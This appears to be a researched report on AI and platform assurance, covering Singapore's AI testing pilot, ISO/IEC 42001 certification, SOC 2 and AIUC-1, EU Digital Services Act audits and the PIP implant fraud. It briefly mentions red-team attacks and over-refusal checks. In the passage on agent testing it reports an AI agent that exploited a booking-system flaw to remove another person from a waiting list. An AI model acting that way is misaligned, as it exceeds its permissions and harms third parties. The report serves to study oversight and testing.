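Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Tests that several industries could share would have saved a lot of work, and some of the pilot's tests were reusable. The testing firm AIDX used generic content-safety benchmarks (standard sets of prompts) on both a public health chatbot and a company search tool. Parasoft applied its standard security rules to code that an AI assistant had rewritten. The tester of a hiring application used impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, much as New York's law requires. At Standard Chartered, PwC reused its existing tools for measuring accuracy and consistency.

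Testers had to rebuild any test that depended on the deployer's own documents, rules or users. PwC wrote new tests for the bank's internal policies. For a customer service chatbot in Malaysia, AIDX wrote attacks that played on local religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. For Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, the subject of the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), Guardrails AI invented types of user with help from airport staff and generated prompts for each. Testers also checked how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

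Testers used ready-made benchmarks on only five of the 17 applications. One reason, according to *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, is that a model that does well on a standard benchmark may still fail once a deployer adds its own data and filters.

IMDA's guidelines similarly list public benchmarks for harmful content and for prompts that try to override an application's safeguards, but none for bias in decisions or leaks of sensitive data, because what is fair or confidential depends on the application. Testers can still reuse attack techniques and ways of detecting a leak. The pilot suggests that testing methods transfer between sectors better than test sets do. A hospital, for example, could use PwC's method of turning instructions into a checklist, but it would need to write its own checklist.

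Seeing an application's internal steps also helped testers. Advai, which tested a fact-checking service, refined its attacks because it knew how the application passed work from one step to the next. Testers of four other applications struggled because they could not trace what happened between the user's question and the final answer.

### From pilot to accreditation

In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. They introduce deployers to testers for free, but the testers may charge. At the launch, the organisers were working towards paying part of deployers' testing fees, with preference for testing done in Singapore. Results stay confidential unless a participant asks to share them, and nobody certifies the application.

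By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Thirteen new cases in ten months is slower than the pilot, but the sandbox accepts only applications that add to the organisers' knowledge, so the number of cases is a poor measure of demand.

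Singapore has also tried to make the methods more uniform. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). In October the foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). All five, or in PwC's case the wider firm, had taken part in the pilot.

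AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts a year and recognises particular testing skills, not an ability to test every kind of AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that even an accredited firm's test covers only the agreed risks and the system as it was when tested. The foundation charges the firms nothing, so it does not depend on their fees. But it wants the market to grow and may introduce accredited firms to customers, which gives it some reason to be lenient when accrediting them.

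On the same day, IMDA released guidelines for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Only three of the pilot's 17 applications had used a model to direct an agent. Chee describes an Australian case in which an agent, told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent got its user into the class could have missed this. IMDA therefore asks testers to examine the agent's logs as well, including which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

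## Certificates for AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Reviewing paperwork, which did not count as a test in Singapore's pilot, is a large part of the certifier's job under this standard, and the certifier need not try the AI at all. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold certificates for at least part of their business, and CEPA, an American think tank, describes the standard as AI's "first global trust mark".

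### What the standard requires

Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt the standard. The organisation first sets the scope, meaning the activities and AI systems its management system will cover. It then writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. India adopted the standard unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

The organisation then carries out two assessments. In the risk assessment, it estimates how likely each risk is and what consequences it would have for the organisation, individuals and society. In the impact assessment, it works out how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. It must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

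The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38 of them, including a process for staff to report concerns, requirements for data quality, event logs while the system is in use, and a way for outsiders to report harm. None is compulsory. The organisation compares its choices with the list and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for every control it includes or leaves out. It may leave out a control, for example, because its own risk assessment did not show a need for it.

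After that, the organisation must continue to run internal audits, have top management review the results, and find and remove the cause of each failure.

One of the 38 controls is to define how the company will verify and validate its AI system, and by what criteria. The standard contains no figure, so the supplier of the hospital's triage tool could set its highest acceptable miss rate at 2% or at 10%. An auditor could fault the supplier for having no limit or for ignoring the one it had, but would find it harder to object to a lenient one. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers, acknowledges that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. A single standard for banks, hospitals and software firms could hardly do so, but as a result two certified companies may hold themselves to very different levels of safety.

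### The audit, stage by stage

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, assesses certifiers with its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that reproduces both sets of rules clause by clause.

The company applies for a particular scope and discloses any consultants who helped it build the management system. It must tell the certifier if it plans to withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access. The rules therefore allow deep access, but they don't require an auditor who is satisfied with the documents to look at a model.

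In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that describe the management system and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They write a report, which the certifier reviews before continuing. In stage 2, they check whether the company follows its own policies and whether the system works in practice, by interviewing staff, watching people work and reading records.

The auditors can read only a sample of the records. Suppose that the triage tool's supplier updated its product 40 times in a year, that its policy requires a risk review before each update, and that it skipped four of the reviews. An auditor who picks eight updates at random has a 39% chance of seeing none of the four:

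(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39

Auditors must warn the company at the closing meeting that they worked from a sample, and repeat the warning in their report.

The auditors report each failure, called a nonconformity, with the requirement it breaches and the evidence for it. They must not suggest a cause or a remedy, because they would then be advising the company whose system they assess. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier needs only an acceptable plan to fix a minor nonconformity, but it must verify the fix for a major one. If it cannot do so within six months, it must repeat stage 2.

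People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which usually covers only part of the management system, and do a fuller recertification audit in the third year. The company must tell the certifier promptly about major changes to its management system. A new model is not necessarily such a change, so a company could replace the model behind its main product the week after an audit and keep its certificate.

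### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports. The newer standard tightens the general rules in three main areas.

Under the new rules, each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging the risk assessment of a company that trains frontier models, though a certifier may send better-qualified people. Because experienced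 auditors are scarce, the rules include a transition period that runs into 2027. During it, trainee team leaders can count three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, in place of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits otherwise expected.

The second change is a binding method for calculating how long an audit must take. Sensiba, an American audit firm, has published figures from this method, which are based on the number of people whose work relates to AI.

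| People in AI-related roles | Auditor days, company that produces AI | Auditor days, company with several roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 17.5 |

An AI producer with ten such people gets half a day of audit per person, while one with 175 gets 13 days in total, or about 36 minutes per person, assuming eight-hour days. Some of this drop is reasonable, because a large company may run all its projects through the same procedures. But 13 days is only 104 hours, about a sixth of the time it took to test a single email-drafting application at Standard Chartered, so nobody should expect a certifier to have tested the company's AI in any depth.

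The third area is impartiality. The general rules already forbid a certifier from selling management-system consultancy and from doing internal audits for its certified clients. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that the ban covers advice on management systems for AI, information security, data protection and risk management, and that a certifier cannot avoid it by calling an internal audit an "inspection". It also forbids the certifier from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another firm. The company being certified still chooses and pays the certifier.

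### Telling an accredited certificate from an unaccredited one

Private certifiers, not ISO, issue the certificates, and an accreditation body may or may not have checked the certifier. At least three national accreditation bodies now run a scheme for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman, which certified both AWS and Anthropic. UKAS accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026, according to CEPA. India's NABCB takes applications.

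A buyer can check a certificate in a few minutes. It should name the certifier, and an accredited certificate will normally also carry the accreditation body's name or symbol. The buyer should then look up the certifier with the accreditation body and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since it may cover only an older standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. Certifiers must also confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, with rare exceptions for reasons such as security. An unaccredited certificate may rest on careful work, but no accreditation body has checked the auditors' qualifications or the number of days they spent on the audit.

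Accreditation also meant less at first than it does now. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 was finalized.

Lists of certified companies need checking too. CEPA's list includes OpenAI, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated in July, shows three audit programmes for its enterprise products, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained a certificate later or for something other than those products.

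### What AWS's certificate covers

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, for example, names the services in scope. When it announced its certification, there were four: Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers build on language models from Amazon and other companies; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Schellman carried out a surveillance audit in November 2025 and had no findings.

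Suppose that the supplier of the triage tool rents its language model through Bedrock. From the certificate, the hospital may infer that:

- an accredited outside firm examined how AWS manages AI risks for Bedrock, and judged that it met the standard;
- AWS has a documented process for assessing those risks and the effects on people, and its managers review how the system performs;
- a year later, auditors who looked at a sample of the evidence found no breach of the standard.

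It may not infer that:

- the model behind the triage tool is accurate, unbiased or hard to misuse, because the certifier did not have to test it;
- the company that trained the model has a certificate, or trained it carefully;
- AWS adopted any particular control from the list of 38, unless the hospital sees the statement of applicability;
- the model behaves as it did at the time of the audit, or was even available then;
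- the tool complies with the law, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit;
- the supplier of the triage tool manages its own AI work well, since AWS's certificate stops at AWS.

To prevent the most common misreading, ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, cites version 1.2, dated four months before the certificate. A customer can ask for the statement of applicability, which is much more informative than the certificate.

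The scope of a certificate can be hard to find. Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for "our AI management system" without specifying which products it covers, though the company offers the document through its Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date but no scope. On a help page, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and deals with its consumer products elsewhere. Microsoft is clearer about the scope for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and gives customers the audit report as well as the certificate.

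### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Many companies that sell AI also have a SOC 2 report, for which a licensed accountant examines the company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Customers get a description of each test and any exceptions, so they can judge weaknesses for themselves. But a SOC 2 examination might establish only that authorised engineers alone can change a model, and not whether the model gives dangerous advice.

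AIUC-1 is much closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it for AI agents, and it includes technical tests that are repeated each quarter. Schellman became its first authorised auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Three months later, Schellman certified the agents that Fieldguide sells to audit firms (Bramwell, 2026).

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
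|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How an organisation manages AI | A service company's controls | An AI agent's security, safety and reliability |
| Does the assessor have to test the AI's behaviour? | No | No | Yes |
| Usual frequency | Yearly visits, full audit every three years | Yearly | Tests every quarter |
| Who checks the assessor | Accreditation body, if there is one | State licensing boards and other accountants | AIUC |

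Quarterly tests suit software that changes every few weeks, and they would catch some faults that a yearly visit to the compliance department would miss. But any finite set of prompts can still miss faults. AIUC-1 also has weaker supervision of its auditors. Zeltser, a security specialist, points out that AIUC itself accredits them, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers answer to a separate body. Like the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, AIUC has some reason to be lenient with the auditors.

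In 2026 AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The accountant examines the company's controls, and technical tests assess how its agents behave. Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's own magazine, calls the offering the first of its kind. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes it but warns that better methods cannot make up for an assessor who lacks expertise or independence. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells all three products and so gains from demand for them, though these warnings do little to promote sales.

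The combination fills a real gap, since neither half covers what the other does. It does not change who pays.

### Cheap reports and the Delve allegations

Start-ups often buy a SOC 2 report because a large customer will not sign a contract without one. Compliance-automation firms speed this up by collecting evidence with software and introducing the start-up to an auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that one of these firms, Delve, had fabricated evidence, written the auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that approved whatever they received. The allegations also cover ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

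The allegations remain unproven. According to Inc., Delve disputes them and attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Templates could explain identical wording, but not the more serious allegation that conclusions were written before an auditor had done any work. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* bases that allegation on an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, but Captain Compliance sells compliance software, so it is not a neutral source. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the claims but found them specific enough to take seriously.

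Customers reportedly paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package with a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and sometimes compliance with American health-privacy law, far less than established auditors charge. Software does make evidence cheaper to collect, so a low price is not a sign of fraud. But software does much less to reduce the time an auditor needs to question that evidence. A start-up buying the package wants the document soon and gains little from a stricter audit, while its own customers often check only that the document exists. An auditor who spends an extra week looking for problems has to charge for it, and tends to lose business to one who doesn't.

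The minimum audit times required by ISO/IEC 42006 should limit this kind of competition, because an accredited certifier cannot win a client by offering to do the work in a day. SOC 2 has no equivalent requirement. But minimum times protect only customers who insist on accreditation. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 27001 also have minimum times, and Delve allegedly used unaccredited firms, according to Inc.

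The accountants' own safeguard is peer review, in which one firm inspects another's work. Journal of Accountancy reports that AICPA's peer review board has issued guidance on spotting risks in SOC 2 work. AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, but these would do little about auditors who never applied the existing criteria.

### Whether certified organisations do better

No published study seems to have measured whether companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have fewer AI failures than companies without one. The best evidence comes from older management-system standards, and it is moderately encouraging.

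*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and sales, jobs and pay grew faster at those that survived. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their emissions more than the others did.

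Well-run organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so simply comparing certified and uncertified organisations would overstate the standards' effect. Both studies tried to correct for this, the first by matching companies and the second by controlling for each facility's past emissions and compliance record. Neither could assign certificates at random, so some of the difference may still reflect better management that predated certification. This matters less to a buyer than to a regulator, because a certificate that only identifies careful companies is still useful, as long as careless companies cannot buy one just as easily.

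The ISO 14001 result is the more relevant of the two because it concerns harm to outsiders rather than the company's own growth. It also depended on American factories having to report their emissions, which let researchers compare certified and uncertified sites on the same measure. AI companies don't publish comparable figures for harmful outputs or incidents. Some certifiers also decline to vouch for results. EY CertifyPoint (2025) certified Google's business-continuity system under a different ISO standard, but stated on the certificate that it gave no assurance about the organisation's performance, citing the limits of working from samples.

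## Accounting firms auditing online platforms under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires every online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an independent auditor to check, at least once a year, whether it meets its duties under the Act. The platform cannot choose whether to be audited or what the audit covers, as a company can with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The duties range from simple ones, such as giving users a point of contact, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing the risks that the platform's services pose to elections, children and public health. These include risks from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

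### Who may audit, and what they must conclude

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets the main rules for these audits. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. For a year before and a year after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters audited. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

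The platform picks its auditor and must check that the auditor is independent and competent. The duty to check comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which the European Commission adopted in October 2023 to specify how auditors should work. The regulation does not exclude a firm that already audits the company's accounts.

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A duty rated "positive with comments" still counts as met. The auditor then gives one opinion on the platform as a whole, and a single negative conclusion makes that opinion negative. A platform that failed one of 80 duties would therefore get the same overall opinion as one that failed all 80. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion on a duty must explain why.

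When an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform has a month to respond and may reject a recommendation if it explains why.

### The method that accountants brought with them

Seventeen of the first 19 audit reports followed ISAE 3000, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). Accountants use this international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial accounts, such as a company's emissions figures. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it is partly reviewing its own work.

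ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state an opinion directly, for example that a platform complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that it found nothing to suggest the platform didn't comply. The EU requires reasonable assurance, which the Commission defines as high but not absolute. Investors expect this level for audited accounts, but it was demanding for duties that nobody had audited before. The audit firm Forvis Mazars said in its comments on the draft rules that platforms and auditors would share an understanding of the criteria by the second round of audits, in 2025.

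Auditors also have to decide which errors matter. An error in a company's accounts is material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on those accounts. An auditor might set the threshold at 5% of profit, so that a company with a profit of €100 million could have errors totalling up to €5 million. This works because accounting errors are all measured in euros, so the auditor can add them up.

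The Commission's rules call for a materiality threshold for each duty, in words or numbers. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reports that EY's audit of Snapchat used a 5% error margin. Such a margin makes sense for late replies to complaints, but it gives an ignored report of a death threat the same weight as an ignored report of spam. It is also hard to say what 5% of a risk to an election would be.

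Auditors test a company's controls to save work. For example, if a platform has a reliable system for spotting overdue complaints, the auditor can examine fewer complaints. Otherwise, the auditor uses substantive testing, which means checking the complaints themselves. KPMG found that about 80% of the procedures in the first round of audits involved substantive testing, alone or together with tests of controls, and suggested that platforms' controls might not yet be reliable or mature enough.

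EY's reports describe a typical sample of 25 items from any population of more than 250. If an item fails, EY tests at least 15 more. By the method used earlier for Singapore's tests, a sample of 25 with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%, as is an extended sample of 40 with one failure. A platform that got 5% of its decisions wrong would have a 28% chance of showing no failures in a sample of 25. Small samples are normal in financial auditing, where they are one piece of evidence among several, but large platforms make millions of moderation decisions.

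### One duty, from the law to the opinion

EY applied this method to risk assessment in its 2024 audit of YouTube. Article 34 of the Act requires YouTube to identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and to consider how its recommender system affects them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes the main steps of EY's work.

EY needed a criterion for a good risk assessment, but the Act doesn't contain one, and the Commission's regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube had used to rate the probability and severity of each risk, along with YouTube's reasons for its ratings. Holznagel found no clear sign that EY had questioned those criteria or made its own estimate of the risks.

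EY then inspected the recommender system's documentation and code, and determined that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. It also read YouTube's reasoning about people who manipulate the service, and judged that YouTube had assessed this risk appropriately. The evidence came from YouTube, but it included code, so EY had deeper access than most evaluators of frontier AI models had at the end of 2025. Holznagel saw no sign that auditors had broadly tested how the platforms behaved in practice.

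YouTube passed its first-round audit on the risk duties. Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found negative conclusions on these duties only for X, and disclaimers only for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But EY stated in the YouTube report that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel argues that these possible flaws are a reason to test the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's report on LinkedIn included similar statements.

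A reader can infer from EY's report that YouTube had a documented process for scoring its risks and that its public description of the recommender system matched the code. The report is much weaker evidence of whether the recommender system harms people.

EY declined to give a conclusion on whether Facebook had met the same duty. The Commission was investigating Facebook at the time, and EY left out 14 provisions because, it said, the investigators might have significant evidence it had not seen. It also said that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully. Guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, had recommended leaving out provisions under investigation in many cases. Albert suspects that the firms were also worried about legal liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

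The firms are partly right, because an open investigation is a good reason to doubt what a platform says about itself. But under the Commission's regulation, an auditor with reasonable doubts must run tests to get the evidence it needs. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly lets an auditor leave one of the platform's duties out of the audit because someone else is investigating it.

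### Letting the platform define the terms

Where EY did reach conclusions on Facebook, it generally copied the text of the Act as its criterion and added "management's definition" of any vague term. For example, Facebook defines handling complaints "without undue delay" as handling them within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as committing at least seven infringements in a year. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

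With a 72-hour limit, an auditor can sample complaints and count those handled late, which is familiar work for an accountant. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether 72 hours is fast enough. Holznagel objects that the auditor is then checking compliance with the platform's reading of the law, when Article 37 requires auditors to check compliance with the law itself. He accepts that auditors who interpreted the Act for themselves would sometimes disagree, as courts do, but thinks this would be useful while the Act's meaning is unsettled.

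FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, partly did this. It ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and it disclosed the benchmark it used.

### What two rounds of audits found

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Holistic AI, a smaller firm, audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results of the first two rounds of audits.

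| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions provide little information, because a single failure makes an opinion negative. The conclusions on individual duties improved, but the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG's figures also don't show whether the improvement reflects better compliance, platforms learning what auditors want to see, or both.

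Auditors tested the same duty in very different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four first-round reports on the duty to let users change how a recommender system works for them. For YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to find. All three platforms passed. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion because it could not get enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year.

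Solarova and colleagues point out that KPMG, the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence, gave the worst result. Anyone comparing the published conclusions would think that TikTok had done worse than Facebook, but KPMG may have applied a stricter test to TikTok. The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

Annabell's *DSA Audits* found similar variation in eight audits of platforms' duty to let influencers label paid posts. The only step common to all eight was asking the platform's managers or staff how they met the duty. Deloitte sampled only one video for its LinkedIn audit. All eight platforms passed, including X, which had no labelling tool and expected users to add hashtags such as #ad.

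### X's new auditor and the Commission's investigations

Unlike the large firms, FTI gave conclusions on matters under investigation. It found that X had failed parts of its risk duties, for example by not properly assessing how its recommender system and advertising affected the risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO withheld conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating.

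Albert sees X's change of auditor as a sign that platforms can shop for a lenient one. X's motives are not public, and AliExpress also changed auditors in that round. But according to KPMG, X's second report contained no negative conclusion on any individual duty. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. In the same situation, EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

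The Commission's decisions should provide a check on the auditors, but so far they provide a weak one, because auditors mostly declined to reach conclusions on the duties it was investigating. By January 2026, KPMG counted 15 investigations, of which three had ended. Two ended after TikTok withdrew a rewards programme and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive personal data. The third ended in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. When Albert wrote that month, the Commission had not yet decided whether X had broken its risk duties, so FTI's most important findings remained untested.

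Officials have sometimes judged platforms no more harshly than the auditors did. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes an EU report in which officials listed serious risks but considered the platforms' measures against them effective.

### What transferred from financial auditing

The accountants' method worked best on duties that can be checked against records, such as telling people promptly what the platform decided about the content they reported and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15% in the first. On the main duty to assess systemic risks, 5% of platforms received a negative conclusion, 45% received a positive conclusion with comments, and 18% had no conclusion. Platforms may be better at assessing risks than at sending notices, but a late notice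 is also much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. KPMG attributes the many comments on the risk duties to their broad and subjective wording, and asks for more guidance.

Other parts of the method depend on the system staying the same. An accountant can test an automated payment control once and rely on it for the year if nobody can change the software without approval. A recommender system shows different things to different users and keeps changing, so a single test provides little evidence about other users or later months.

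Researchers have proposed better tests. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform recommends to them. They cite an earlier study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have missed this error. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that auditors sample posts in every EU language, including before elections, and have at least two people judge each post independently.

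Even with perfect tests, auditors would need a limit against which to judge the results. If 3% of the videos shown to a simulated 14-year-old promoted extreme dieting, the auditor would still need to know whether 3% was too much. ISAE 3000 is designed for work that starts with suitable criteria already in place. Financial auditors use accounting standards that the audited company did not write, but the auditors of systemic risk had mainly the platforms' own benchmarks.

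Hiring a different kind of auditor would not fix this. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and concluded that private firms can audit the governance of AI companies but that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of models. The platform audits fit the conclusion about private firms fairly well, since the firms were better at checking procedures than at judging risks. But a public auditor of YouTube would also have had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

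Regulators can supply some of the missing criteria. In the first round, EY accepted Meta's definition of "reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, which relied on the age the user had stated. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which a stated age is no longer enough. The guidelines are not binding, but in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) expect them to shape the third round of audits, which covers 2025–26.

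## Product certification in Europe, from breast implants to the AI Act

Platform auditors report on services that are already running, but for many riskier physical products, the EU requires an outside check before the first sale. The manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The manufacturer needs this body's certificate before it can apply the CE marking, which lets it sell the product throughout the EU. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends this system to some AI. The EU adopted many of its present rules for notified bodies in response to a fraud involving breast implants.

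### How a certified factory switched its silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. In October 1997 the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, the procedures and records it used to design, make and check the implants. PIP had told TÜV that it used a particular brand of silicone gel. Criminal investigators later found that from October 2002 it had also used an unapproved industrial gel. *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, records that TÜV renewed its approval in October 2002 and again in 2004 and 2007.

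EU law gave the certifier three main tasks. It had to audit PIP's quality system, which included inspecting the factory. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, it also had to examine a file describing the implant's design, manufacture and performance. It had to return periodically to check that PIP was following the approved system. The certifier could also arrive unannounced, order tests and demand any relevant information, but the law did not say when it had to use these powers.

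The design file could not reveal the fraud, because PIP wrote the file and named the approved gel in it. TÜV's visits did not reveal it either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and states that TÜV never inspected business records or had the implants examined. TÜV told the French courts, however, that it had carried out 13 audits, and those courts found that its auditors had looked at purchase orders for raw materials. PIP concealed its orders for the unapproved gel during audits but took no particular care to hide them at other times.

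PIP's purchase orders did contain a clue. From 2002, the company ordered too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it ordered none. A hypothetical factory that makes 50,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 15 tonnes of gel. If it ordered only 5 tonnes of the approved gel and had no large stock, about two-thirds of its implants must contain something else.

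TÜV objected that this comparison went beyond a certifier's ordinary work. PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier, so the auditors would have had to separate the orders, allow for stocks and cancellations, and work out how much gel each type of implant needed. That is true of an ordinary year, but the auditors should have asked about a whole year without any purchases.

The auditors did find other recurring faults, in sterilisation and in the handling of complaints. According to the Cour de cassation, they played these down and recommended keeping the certificate. Most of the auditors came from TÜV's French company, which had grown closer to PIP. It also managed PIP's commercial relations with the German notified body, including the fee.

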